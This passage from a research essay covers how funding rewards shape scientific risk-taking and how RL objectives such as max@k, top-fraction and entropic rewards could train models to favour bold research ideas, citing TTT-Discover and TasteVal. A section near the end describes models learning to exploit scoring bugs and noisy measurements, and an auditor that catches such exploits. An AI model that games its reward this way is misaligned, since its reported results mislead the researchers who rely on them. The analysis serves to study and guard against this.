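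Still, the reviewers' foresight was modest. By the economists' estimate, a grant with a score of 0 produces about 1.6 times as many top-0.1% papers as one with a score of 20. The imaginary judge who was right about 90% of breakthroughs and 90% of failures raised the success rate 8.7-fold. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because these grants had already beaten many other applications. The data don't include rejected applications, so they can't show how many poor ideas the reviewers screened out or how many breakthroughs they turned away.

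Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them, an idea that *Research Funding* also defends. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its programs. A lottery would lose the small gain in average citations that the scores provide, but it would show what happens to proposals that reviewers rank lower. A learner that sees only the reviewers' favorites never gets that information.

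How funders combine reviewers' scores may matter as much as the reviewers' skill. Agencies usually average the scores, and *Choose Your Moments* points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. An idea rated 10, 2 and 2 loses to one with three ratings of 5, even if the reviewer who gave the 10 saw something the others missed. In an experiment, a large sample of active biomedical researchers made funding choices that departed from the agencies' averaging rule. An AI system that averages the scores of several judges would have the same weakness.

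### Whether rewards for results favor safe work

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) measured how often scientists take risks in biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. An article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that no earlier article had mentioned. Between 1983 and 2008, 86% of the links repeated earlier ones. Untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links, but the share of scientists' links that were new hardly changed.

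The bolder articles had more citations, with an average of 8.38 for repeats, 11.00 for new links and 12.90 for jumps. But a bold project is also more likely to produce no article at all. If p is the chance that a project leads to a publication, a new link earns as many citations on average as a repeat when

p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38

A new link can therefore be expected to bring as many citations as a repeat only if its chance of publication is at least 76% of the repeat's. For a jump, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the actual figures are lower, which would make the safe strategy better for anyone who wants citations. They couldn't check this because their data don't include projects that never led to a publication. If they are right, the scientists had correctly learned what the reward favored, much as Si and colleagues' proposer did when the penalty for a crash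 was far larger than any reward a breakthrough could bring.

Research funders can also discourage risk directly, by ending support for scientists whose bold projects haven't worked yet. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths of grants, adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the type of grant.

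| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the least risky | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either big successes or failures | 9.5 points lower | 20.5% |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower | 24.4% |
| Moving away from the investigator's own earlier research | 6.9 points lower | 15.2% |
| Studying something different from others in the field | 4.0 points lower | 9.5% |

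All four measures come from what the first grant produced, so reviewers may sometimes have been reacting to poor results rather than boldness. This is most likely for the first measure, which counts failures as a sign of risk. When the NIH did renew risky grants, patents cited their later papers more often than those from safer renewals, which suggests that the bar for risky work was too high rather than that reviewers were rightly penalizing worse projects. More novel work was renewed at higher rates, so reviewers didn't object to everything new. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found a larger penalty for new investigators, who have no earlier successes to point to.

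### What changed when failure cost less

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and usually renews the appointment at least once. Scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for another source. A theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote *Incentives and Creativity*, predicts that such terms encourage exploration. Tolerating early failure makes it safe to try something new, and rewarding long-term success gives people a reason to make it work.

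HHMI's decisions matched its promises. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A better publication record improved a scientist's chances of renewal at the second review but made no clear difference at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and dropped anyone in either group without a good match. HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations, and nearly twice as many in the top 1%. The HHMI scientists also turned to newer topics and changed topics more. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prizewinners.

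The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of riskier projects, since a scientist who had simply become more successful should have fewer flops. But the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers, so flops made up roughly the same share of their work as before, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different statistical methods. Their choice of topics is therefore stronger evidence than their flops that they took more risks.

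The study wasn't randomized, and HHMI may be good at picking scientists who are about to do their best work. HHMI's scientists also had more money and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The two groups did about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that the longer terms made no difference.

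### Novel papers take longer to succeed

Citations show a similar delay. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations from distant areas. Only 11% of papers had any such combination. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of ending up in the top 1% by citations than similar papers with no new combination.

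In the first three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They overtook the others in the fourth year, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. A judge who learned from early citation counts would therefore underrate novelty. Even over 14 years, 40% higher odds raise a 1% chance to only about 1.4%, so novelty alone is a weak predictor of breakthroughs.

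This measure of novelty did poorly in a later test. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared it with the tags, such as "new finding", that experts gave to biomedical papers they recommended. Papers that scored high on Wang's measure didn't consistently get the tags that indicate novelty. An older measure, which looks for rare rather than entirely new combinations of journals, did better, though the link was weak. A score one standard deviation higher on the older measure went with 7.5% more "new finding" tags.

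Bornmann and colleagues say Wang's measure also counts a new combination only if another paper uses it within three years. This use of hindsight may exaggerate how well novel papers do, because it leaves out those whose combinations nobody took up. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019) instead looked for rare pairs of keywords in more than ten million papers, and found that high novelty raised citations by over 40%. So there is decent evidence that unusual papers do well in the end. The evidence that they start slowly is less secure, although Zhang and Evans found the same delay for papers that surprised language models.

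### Whether past winners are good teachers

One way to learn about breakthroughs is to study the people who made them. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 scientific prizes made new links and jumps more often than other scientists. In *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, Tian et al. (2025) compared more than 23,000 winners of 2,460 prizes with scientists who had equally good records up to the year of the prize. The winners' work was more innovative, for example in combining existing ideas in new ways.

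Neither comparison shows that other scientists should copy them, because neither can count bold scientists who failed so early that they left hardly any papers. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that top performers can be less skilled, on average, than people who did slightly less well, because extreme results often come from unreliable methods and luck.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each try 100 safe ideas, each with a 50% chance of saving 1 day of computing. Another 1,000 each try 100 bold ideas, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 200 days. The safe researchers save about 50 days each, and hardly any of them save more than 70. The bold researchers save only 10 days on average, but about 49 of them have at least one success and so save 200 days or more, which is more than any safe researcher. Anyone who copied the methods of those 49 for the next 100 ideas could expect to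 save 10 days instead of 50.

If the bold ideas succeeded once in 200 tries, as in the original example, bold researchers would again hold all the top places, and copying them would be right. A list of winners is therefore not enough to judge whether their risks were worth taking.

Start-up investors face an extreme version of this problem. According to benkuhn's *Searching for outliers* (2022), the investment firm Y Combinator had funded 3,200 companies by November 2021, and the five most valuable made up about 65% of their total value of $575 billion. An investor who picked 30 of these companies at random would have had about a 4.6% chance of including one of the five. Among 1,000 such investors, about 46 would by luck alone have held portfolios worth at least 20 times as much as a typical rival's.

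Venture investors repeat their successes to some extent. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson reported in 2020 that each additional stock-market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher among its later ones. But the advantage faded with time, and the firms showed no lasting ability to choose the right industries and places. The most likely explanation is that early success brings better opportunities, because founders and other investors want to work with a firm that has a famous success. A model that proposes ideas doesn't get this advantage, because its record doesn't bring it better ideas. Repeated success at new ideas is therefore better evidence of judgment in a model than repeated success is in an investor.

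### Where the comparison with a trained model holds

Two of these difficulties also apply to training a model. Few breakthroughs are available to learn from, and an idea's full payoff may appear only long after the first experiment, as it did with Muon. Training that rewards ideas after a short fixed period would miss any payoff that takes longer, however many ideas it tested, just as a funder would if it reviewed scientists after three years.

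Scientists differ from models mainly in having careers at stake. A scientist who loses a grant may have to close a laboratory and lay off its staff. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private program, in which 78% said they would change their research a great deal if they didn't have to satisfy funding agencies. A model has no salary or reputation to protect, so its caution has to come from its training, for instance through the hot stove effect.

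A model can also learn from far more trials than a person. A scientist who spent a career on 30 bold projects, each with a 1 in 200 chance of success, would have an 86% chance of never succeeding. An AI system that tried 10,000 would expect about 50 successes, give or take 7. Running so many projects makes the system's results depend much less on luck. James Evans, a co-author of the study of biomedical chemistry, has proposed giving scientists some of the same protection. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, he suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people so that they can spread risk over several projects.

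An organization that can pool risk may not do so. The NIH funds thousands of projects and could afford many failures, but it still renewed risky grants less often, perhaps because its panels judge proposals one at a time. A system that trains on small batches of ideas could behave the same way, even if it tested 10,000 ideas in total.

Pooling also works best when the projects don't all depend on the same opinion. Thousands of scientists have different hunches, and some ignore advice. Capecchi could pursue the rejected project because the NIH had funded his application as a whole and let him choose which projects to work on. If an automated laboratory runs only the experiments its judge approves, it can't pursue a project the judge rejects.

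## Training objectives that reward the best idea instead of the average one

A laboratory that tests 200 ways to speed up the same training step will probably adopt only the fastest. The best result in a batch is therefore a better target than the average, and it favors bold ideas much more. In the running example, bold ideas save only twice as much time as safe ones on average. But the best of 200 safe ideas almost certainly saves 1 day, while the best of 200 bold ideas saves about 127 days on average, because there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) that at least one of them saves 200 days.

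Training should not target the single best result when gains add up. Suppose bold ideas succeeded only once in 2,000 tries, so that on average each saved a fifth as much time as a safe one. The best of 200 bold ideas would still save 19 days on average. But a laboratory that could combine all its gains would save 100 days with 200 safe ideas and only 20 with 200 bold ones. The nanoGPT speedrun is closer to the case where gains combine, because each record builds on the last.

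Si and colleagues trained their model to maximize the average reward, but several newer methods train for the best result directly.

### The best of k attempts

The most literal target is the expected maximum of k attempts, which researchers call max@k:

max@k = E[max(R₁, …, R_k)]

When answers are only right or wrong, the expected score of the best of k attempts is the chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. With k = 8, raising p by one percentage point raises pass@k about 90 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

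*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to estimate max@k from a group of n outputs by averaging the highest reward in every subset of k. This average is a weighted sum of the rewards, in which the i-th smallest has weight C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight ideas and k = 4, the best idea has half the weight, the second best has 29%, and the worst three have none.

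To train a model, the algorithm also has to assign credit to each idea. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an idea beats the best of k − 1 others:

credit = E[max(0, R − best of k − 1 others)]

An idea that saves 1 day gets no credit when another idea in the comparison also saves a day, while an idea that saves 200 days keeps nearly all of its credit. If a model proposes safe and bold ideas equally often and k = 8, bold ideas get about 15 times as much credit as safe ones on average, compared with twice as much under ordinary average reward.

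This credit is never negative, which makes the updates noisier than they need to be. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline calculated without the idea in question, so the resulting advantages in each group add up to zero. On a small Llama model, this cut the variance of the updates by 77.4% compared with using the credit alone.

Training for larger k is a disadvantage when users want a single answer. When Walder and Karkhanis trained the model Gemma 2 for k = 8 instead of k = 1, the share of mathematics problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 42.6% to 48.4%, but the share it solved on the first attempt fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. They address this by changing k during training. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies max@k to programming tasks with graded rewards.

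The right k for a laboratory is roughly the number of ideas it tests before adopting one. But Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when the group has fewer than k outputs, so a round of 128 ideas is too small to train for the best of 200 with an unbiased estimate. Too many successes can also stop learning. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, on right-or-wrong tasks, the weight on an answer drops to zero once a group has so few failures that any k of its outputs would include a success.

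Learning a near-optimal strategy for max@k can also take about k times as many samples as learning one for average reward, as Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*. A small chance of a large payoff matters more when the learner gets k attempts, so the learner has to estimate that chance more precisely. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't include the extra difficulty of infinite variance.

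Poiani and colleagues also show that a learner should adapt between attempts. Suppose a safe option yields 0.5 nine times in ten, a risky one yields 1 a quarter of the time, and the learner has two attempts. Trying each once gives an expected best payoff of 0.588. Starting with the safe option, and trying the risky one only if the safe one succeeds, gives 0.608. With many attempts, the advantage of adapting can reach about 24%. The only thing the learner needs to know about earlier attempts is the highest payoff so far, so a laboratory with a small gain could decide whether to take a bigger risk next without considering its other results.

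### Training on the top few percent

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, introduced a simpler approach, the risk-seeking policy gradient. They trained a small neural network to find the formula behind a set of data points. The objective is the average reward of the top fraction ε of outputs:

J = E[R | R ≥ R_ε]

R_ε is the reward that only a fraction ε of outputs exceed. Each output above this threshold gets an advantage of R − R_ε, and the algorithm ignores the rest.

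On 12 standard test formulas, with 100 runs for each, the risk-seeking method recovered the exact formula 83.6% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same network trained on average reward. For the formula √x, the rates were 96% and 5%, even though the network trained on average reward ended with the higher average reward. That network's best results stopped improving early, while those of the risk-seeking version kept improving.

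In the running example, this rule stops training from pushing the model away from bold ideas whenever a group contains no breakthrough. Suppose a group has 64 safe and 64 bold ideas, and ε = 5%. About a quarter of the group are safe successes, so the threshold is 1 day. If no bold idea succeeds, nothing exceeds the threshold and the model doesn't change. If one bold idea succeeds, it gets an advantage of 199 and every other idea gets zero.

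The weakness is that ε also determines how poor a gamble the objective will reward. A model that proposes only safe ideas has a top-5% average of 1 day. If bold ideas succeed less than 5% of the time, a model that proposes only bold ideas has a top-5% average equal to its average payoff divided by 0.05. Bold ideas therefore score higher as long as they save more than 0.05 days on average, a tenth of what safe ideas save. The method also discards 95% of the results, which wastes a lot of compute when each one requires a training run.

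### The entropic objective

The third approach keeps every result but gives high ones exponentially more weight. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximize

J = (1/β) · log E[e^(βR)]

As β approaches zero, J becomes the average reward, and as β grows, J approaches the maximum. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it pays a bonus for spread. The advantage of an output is

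(1/β) · (e^(βR) / group mean of e^(βR) − 1)

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit using 100 options with fixed rewards. The learner starts near an option worth 0.6, while the best option is worth 1. It stayed at 0.6 when trained on average reward but reached 1 when trained with β of at least 4. They prove that ordinary training can make the learner less likely to choose the best option if another option is also above average, and that a large enough β prevents this. But they also prove that raising β too far slows learning. The proofs use exact averages over all options, so they don't address the difficulty of finding a rare success.

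The table compares the objectives for models that propose only one kind of idea. The last column uses the bold ideas that succeed once in 2,000 tries.

| Objective | Safe ideas | Bold ideas, 1 in 200 | Bold ideas, 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Best of 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Best of 200 | 1 | 127 | 19 |
| Average of the top 5% | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
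| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 0.5 | 94 | 50 |

A fivefold change in β reverses the ranking in the last column. The right value of β also depends on the unit of payoff, so a designer who measured savings in hours instead of days would have to divide β by 24 to get the same training.

With Pareto payoffs, the problem is worse. E[e^(βR)] is infinite for every positive β, because the exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks, and the same is true of lognormal payoffs. A real batch of n ideas still has a finite average, but the largest payoff dominates it, and the estimate of J is then roughly

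largest payoff − log(n)/β

This estimate keeps growing with the batch size instead of converging. The best of k and the average of the top 5% have finite values when the tail index is above 1, but estimates of them are noisy.

A logarithmic reward can keep the objective finite. If an idea makes training M times as efficient and the reward is log M, the objective becomes (1/β) · log E[M^β], which is finite for Pareto gains when β is below the tail index. When β is near zero, this objective ranks kinds of ideas by their average log gain, which undervalues bold ones. Setting β = 1 ranks them by their average gain instead, so a designer can use logarithmic rewards and still target the true average, although a finite batch will still estimate that average poorly.

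### Searching for the heaviest tail

A laboratory may also want to decide how to divide its trials among broad kinds of ideas, such as optimizers and data filters. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, study this allocation problem when only the largest payoff counts. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) traces the problem to Cicirello and Smith (2005).

If the chance of a payoff above x is about C·x^−α, the expected best of n trials is approximately

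(C·n)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Suppose one kind of idea has a tail index of 2 and a mean payoff of 10, and another has an index of 1.3 and a mean of 4.3. After 1,000 trials, the expected best is about 280 for the first kind and 800 for the second. With fewer than about 20 trials, the first kind is the better choice. A small laboratory and a large one could therefore be right to pursue different kinds of ideas even if they agreed about the odds.

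Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first tries every kind a minimum number of times. It then estimates C and α for each, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the kind with the highest optimistic forecast of its best payoff. Carpentier and Valko prove that as the number of trials grows, the algorithm's shortfall compared with always choosing the best kind becomes negligible relative to the payoff.

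The guarantee requires every tail index to be above 1, and the learner must know in advance a limit on how far each distribution departs from an exact Pareto curve. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that this limit cannot be learned from the data. Even when the limit is fairly favorable, the error in the estimate of 1/α shrinks only as the cube root of the number of trials, so halving it takes eight times the data. A laboratory with a few dozen results of each kind would find these requirements hard to meet.

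An algorithm can also reach a high maximum payoff without identifying the best option. In the simulations in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021), ExtremeHunter came close to the best achievable maximum but did poorly at choosing the best option most often.

### TTT-Discover

TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), is the most prominent system that trains a language model this way. It continues to train the open model gpt-oss-120b while the model works on a single problem. It runs for 50 steps of 512 attempts each and returns the best solution it has found. This costs about $500 per problem.

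The system combines the entropic objective with an archive of earlier solutions, which serve as starting points for new attempts. To choose a starting point s, it calculates

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution that grew directly out of s, or the reward of s itself if the system hasn't built on s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c is a constant. Similar formulas in game-playing systems use the average result for Q. TTT-Discover uses the maximum, so a starting point with one excellent descendant keeps its high score however many poor ones it has.

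The table shows results from mathematics, programming contests and the design of kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The fourth column gives the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
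| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none listed | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

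TTT-Discover set a new record on every task in the table except the second inequality. On an older processor, the A100, its TriMul kernel took less than half as long as the best human one. TTT-Discover matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems and did not beat the best human kernel on another task. On a benchmark for removing noise from single-cell data, it improved the score from 0.64 to 0.71, though an ordinary evolutionary search reached 0.70.

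A comparison on the TriMul task separates the effect of the objective from that of the archive. The table shows the runtime of each version's fastest kernel in microseconds.

| Training | With the archive | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Entropic objective, fixed β | 1,484 | not tested |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

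With the archive, training on average reward made the best kernel only 4% faster than no training did, while the entropic objective cut its runtime by 42%. Without the archive, neither objective achieved much. This is good evidence that rewarding the best result can help, but it comes from a single task. The archive alone also produced most of the improvement over independent attempts.

The payoffs in these tasks also don't have heavy tails. The reward for a kernel is proportional to 1 divided by its runtime, so halving the runtime only doubles the reward, and the improvement on the Erdős problem was about 0.01%. Attempts often earn partial rewards, which lets the model improve in small steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the method can't yet handle sparse or right-or-wrong rewards, and a bold idea that nearly always earns nothing has a sparse reward.

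The adaptive β could work against bold ideas. For each group, the system raises β until the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log 2). Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose this rule partly to stop a few outliers from dominating the update. But the rule also makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. In a group of 64 with one success, that success gets an advantage of about 28 whether it saves 1 day or 200.

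Suppose such a group contains 32 safe ideas, half of which succeed, and 32 bold ones. In 85% of groups, no bold idea succeeds, and the bold ideas' advantages add up to about −24. In groups with one bold success, they add up to about +18. The average over all groups is about −18, so this rule alone would move the model toward safe ideas, even though safe ideas are worth half as much as bold ones. The archive would partly offset this shift by keeping any bold success as a starting point.

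### Whether this training teaches judgment

TTT-Discover searches well for a solution to one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't claim more than that. They describe the trained model as only a means to a single solution, and they start again from the original model for each new problem. During training, the system timed its kernels only on H100 processors, but the kernels were also faster than the best human-written ones on three other types of processor. This shows that a solution can transfer between machines, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at choosing ideas for other problems.

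Some of what the model learns may be specific enough to write down. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced TTT-Discover's weight updates with written lessons from earlier attempts, kept the rest of the framework, and found this an effective and cheaper alternative. Such lessons can help with one problem without improving judgment about the next.

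Two other systems focus more closely on the choice of ideas. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to propose high-level changes, which a stronger, fixed model turns into complete solutions. This separates strategy from coding, so the small model learns something closer to research judgment. *MELD* (2026) trains several research models together with a coordinator and rewards the whole team for the best result within its budget. Both systems still train on the problem they are trying to solve.

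Training for the best of k attempts can improve skills that carry over to new problems, at least in mathematics. On average across five benchmarks, Takashiro and colleagues' method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) trains a model to manage its own test-time training and reports gains on kinds of tasks the model wasn't trained on. In one case, a model trained on code, general reasoning and logic games improved most on grid puzzles. But these tasks have known answers and quick feedback, so the results don't show that a model can learn which research directions will succeed.

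### Bonuses for unfamiliar ideas

Rewarding the best result doesn't guarantee variety. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems and sorted the correct solutions into families of algorithms. By the fifth round, the variety had fallen to the equivalent of about 1.6 equally common families. They attribute such narrowing to training on average reward, but TTT-Discover already used the entropic objective, so the narrowing must also have another cause.

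Their remedy is a bonus for kinds of solutions that the model has learned little about. They train five slightly different versions of the model and measure how much their predictions differ for each next word or symbol. If all five spread their probability over the same options, the text may simply be ambiguous. If each gives a high probability to a different option, the model has probably had too little training on that kind of solution. The bonus depends on the 7% of positions where the predictions differ most, and it grows as the model's output becomes more predictable. Because the five versions learn from the same results, they would soon become alike, so another term in the objective keeps them different.

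With the bonus, variety stayed equivalent to about 2.7 families, and the best result improved on three of the four problems. The runs used a small model and only 64 attempts per round, so the gains might shrink in a longer search. Disagreement also shows only that an idea is unfamiliar, so if most unfamiliar ideas are bad, much of the budget will go to bad ideas when the bonus is large.

A system can also spread its search deliberately without any training. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe an agent that groups ideas into research directions, ranks them, and decides for each trial whether to pursue a promising direction or explore a neglected one. They show that if G of K possible directions are competitive, trying

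(K/G) · log(1/δ)

different directions is enough to find a competitive one with probability at least 1 − δ. If one direction in 20 is competitive, 60 directions give a 95% chance. With one in 200, the number is about 600, almost the same as the number of bold ideas a learner must try to be 95% sure of seeing a success.

On the study's two groups of benchmark tasks, AIM's average score was 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points higher than the next best system's. But on a task about selecting training data, AIM scored 61.8, while an evolutionary search that kept refining its best program scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suggest that this task rewards refining a single recipe. Searching broadly is most useful when good directions are rare and a few trials are enough to recognize one.

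### Lucky measurements and flaws in the scoring

An objective that rewards extreme results also rewards large measurement errors. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 worthless ideas, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 day. The average measured saving will be close to zero, but the largest will be about 2.7 days, which is more than any safe idea can actually save. A model trained to maximize the best of 200 results could therefore get a higher reward by proposing ideas whose results are hard to measure precisely.

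Flaws in the scoring are more dangerous because they can produce far larger numbers. Suppose one idea in 10,000 exploits a bug that makes it appear to save 10,000 days. The bug adds only 1 day to the average score, but it adds about 198 days to the expected best of 200, more than the 127 days that genuine bold ideas add. Once the model finds the bug, an objective that favors the largest scores will quickly teach it to exploit the bug again.

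Retesting the top-scoring results catches many that were lucky. For the TriMul task on the H100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues selected the 20 fastest kernels from training, timed each three more times, and submitted the one with the best average. This makes a lucky result less likely to be submitted, but the model has already learned from the original scores. To protect training as well, a laboratory has to check unusually good results before using them as rewards.

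AIM includes a check of this kind. An auditor examines each program and discards results that exploit the scoring or don't address the task. When Choi and colleagues turned the auditor off on one task, the final score fell from 90.5% to 87.6%, even though flagged results then counted toward it. Choi and colleagues attribute this to invalid results misleading later rounds of the search. (The auditor also corrects the record when a program doesn't match the idea it was meant to test, so catching exploits may explain only part of the difference.)

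Some solutions follow every rule but improve the score more than they advance the goal behind it. The TriMul contest organizers noted that the winning kernels stored some numbers at lower precision. The contest allowed this, but it could cause numerical instability in full-scale use. A biologist who reviewed the single-cell method similarly warned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

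### Rare successes remain rare

Changing the objective doesn't make a bold idea more likely to work. Under any objective, a group of 64 safe and 64 bold ideas contains no bold success 73% of the time, and training on such a group pushes the model away from bold ideas. Training for the best of 8 reduces that push from about a fifth to about a fiftieth of the push toward bold ideas after one success. The model is then more likely to keep proposing bold ideas until one works, but it still has to learn from that one success what made the idea good.

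Training for too long on quick feedback can remove the variety that the search needs. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a model with ordinary GRPO on kernel tasks and found that one or two steps worked best. In one version, performance peaked at 55.0% after the first step and then declined. The paper suggests that discovery problems with sparse rewards may need longer training, such as the 50 steps in TTT-Discover, but the paper's own runs used only 320 attempts in total, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600.

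## Whether judgment learned from quick experiments carries over to breakthroughs

Even with a better training objective, a model has to wait for bold ideas to succeed before it can learn from them. The wait may matter less than it seems, because research judgment includes many smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next, whether an odd result deserves a second look, and when to give up on a method. Many of these get feedback within hours or days. If practice at them also makes a model better at picking promising bold ideas, it could learn that skill mostly from ordinary experiments.

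### Learning from short feedback loops

People seem to acquire research taste partly through quick experiments. A doctoral student who designs two experiments a week sees about 100 results a year, but may choose only one project in that time and wait months to find out whether the choice was good. The student therefore becomes a good judge of experiments long before becoming a good judge of projects. The hope is that the first skill helps with the second, because someone who can predict how experiments will turn out also has a better idea of which untried methods could work.

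A model can get much more feedback from quick experiments than a person can. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online forum post, uses "taste" to mean how much a researcher learns per experiment, and starts from a guess that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile. It argues that because these two groups differ very little in brains, genes and experience, small changes to a mind can bring large gains in taste, and AI systems could go far beyond the human range. One reply proposes training models to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could practice on. A model could then skip experiments whose results are nearly certain.

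However, part of the tenfold difference could be luck. When payoffs are heavy-tailed, researchers with equal taste end up with very unequal records, and the few who happen to have a breakthrough look far more gifted than the rest.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the skill that the reply proposes to train. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score won't change and the lowest error that random variation allows. But the scoring divides each error by the typical change between earlier experiments and caps the result at 2. Missing an enormous improvement would therefore add no more to a model's error than missing a fairly large one, so the test can't show whether models are learning to foresee breakthroughs.

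### What TasteVal measured

TasteVal is the best measurement so far of judgment on problems with quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training text and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the baseline. The 20 AI models they tested made six attempts at each task. Every attempt, human or AI, had one H100 processor for up to 40 hours of computing, and the same coding agent ran the experiments.

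The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is impressive because the baseline is the best of several experts, while the model's figure is an average over all its attempts. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

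Before December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skill carries over, with the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improving as fast as the parts it measures.

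### Why the multiplier would hardly register a breakthrough

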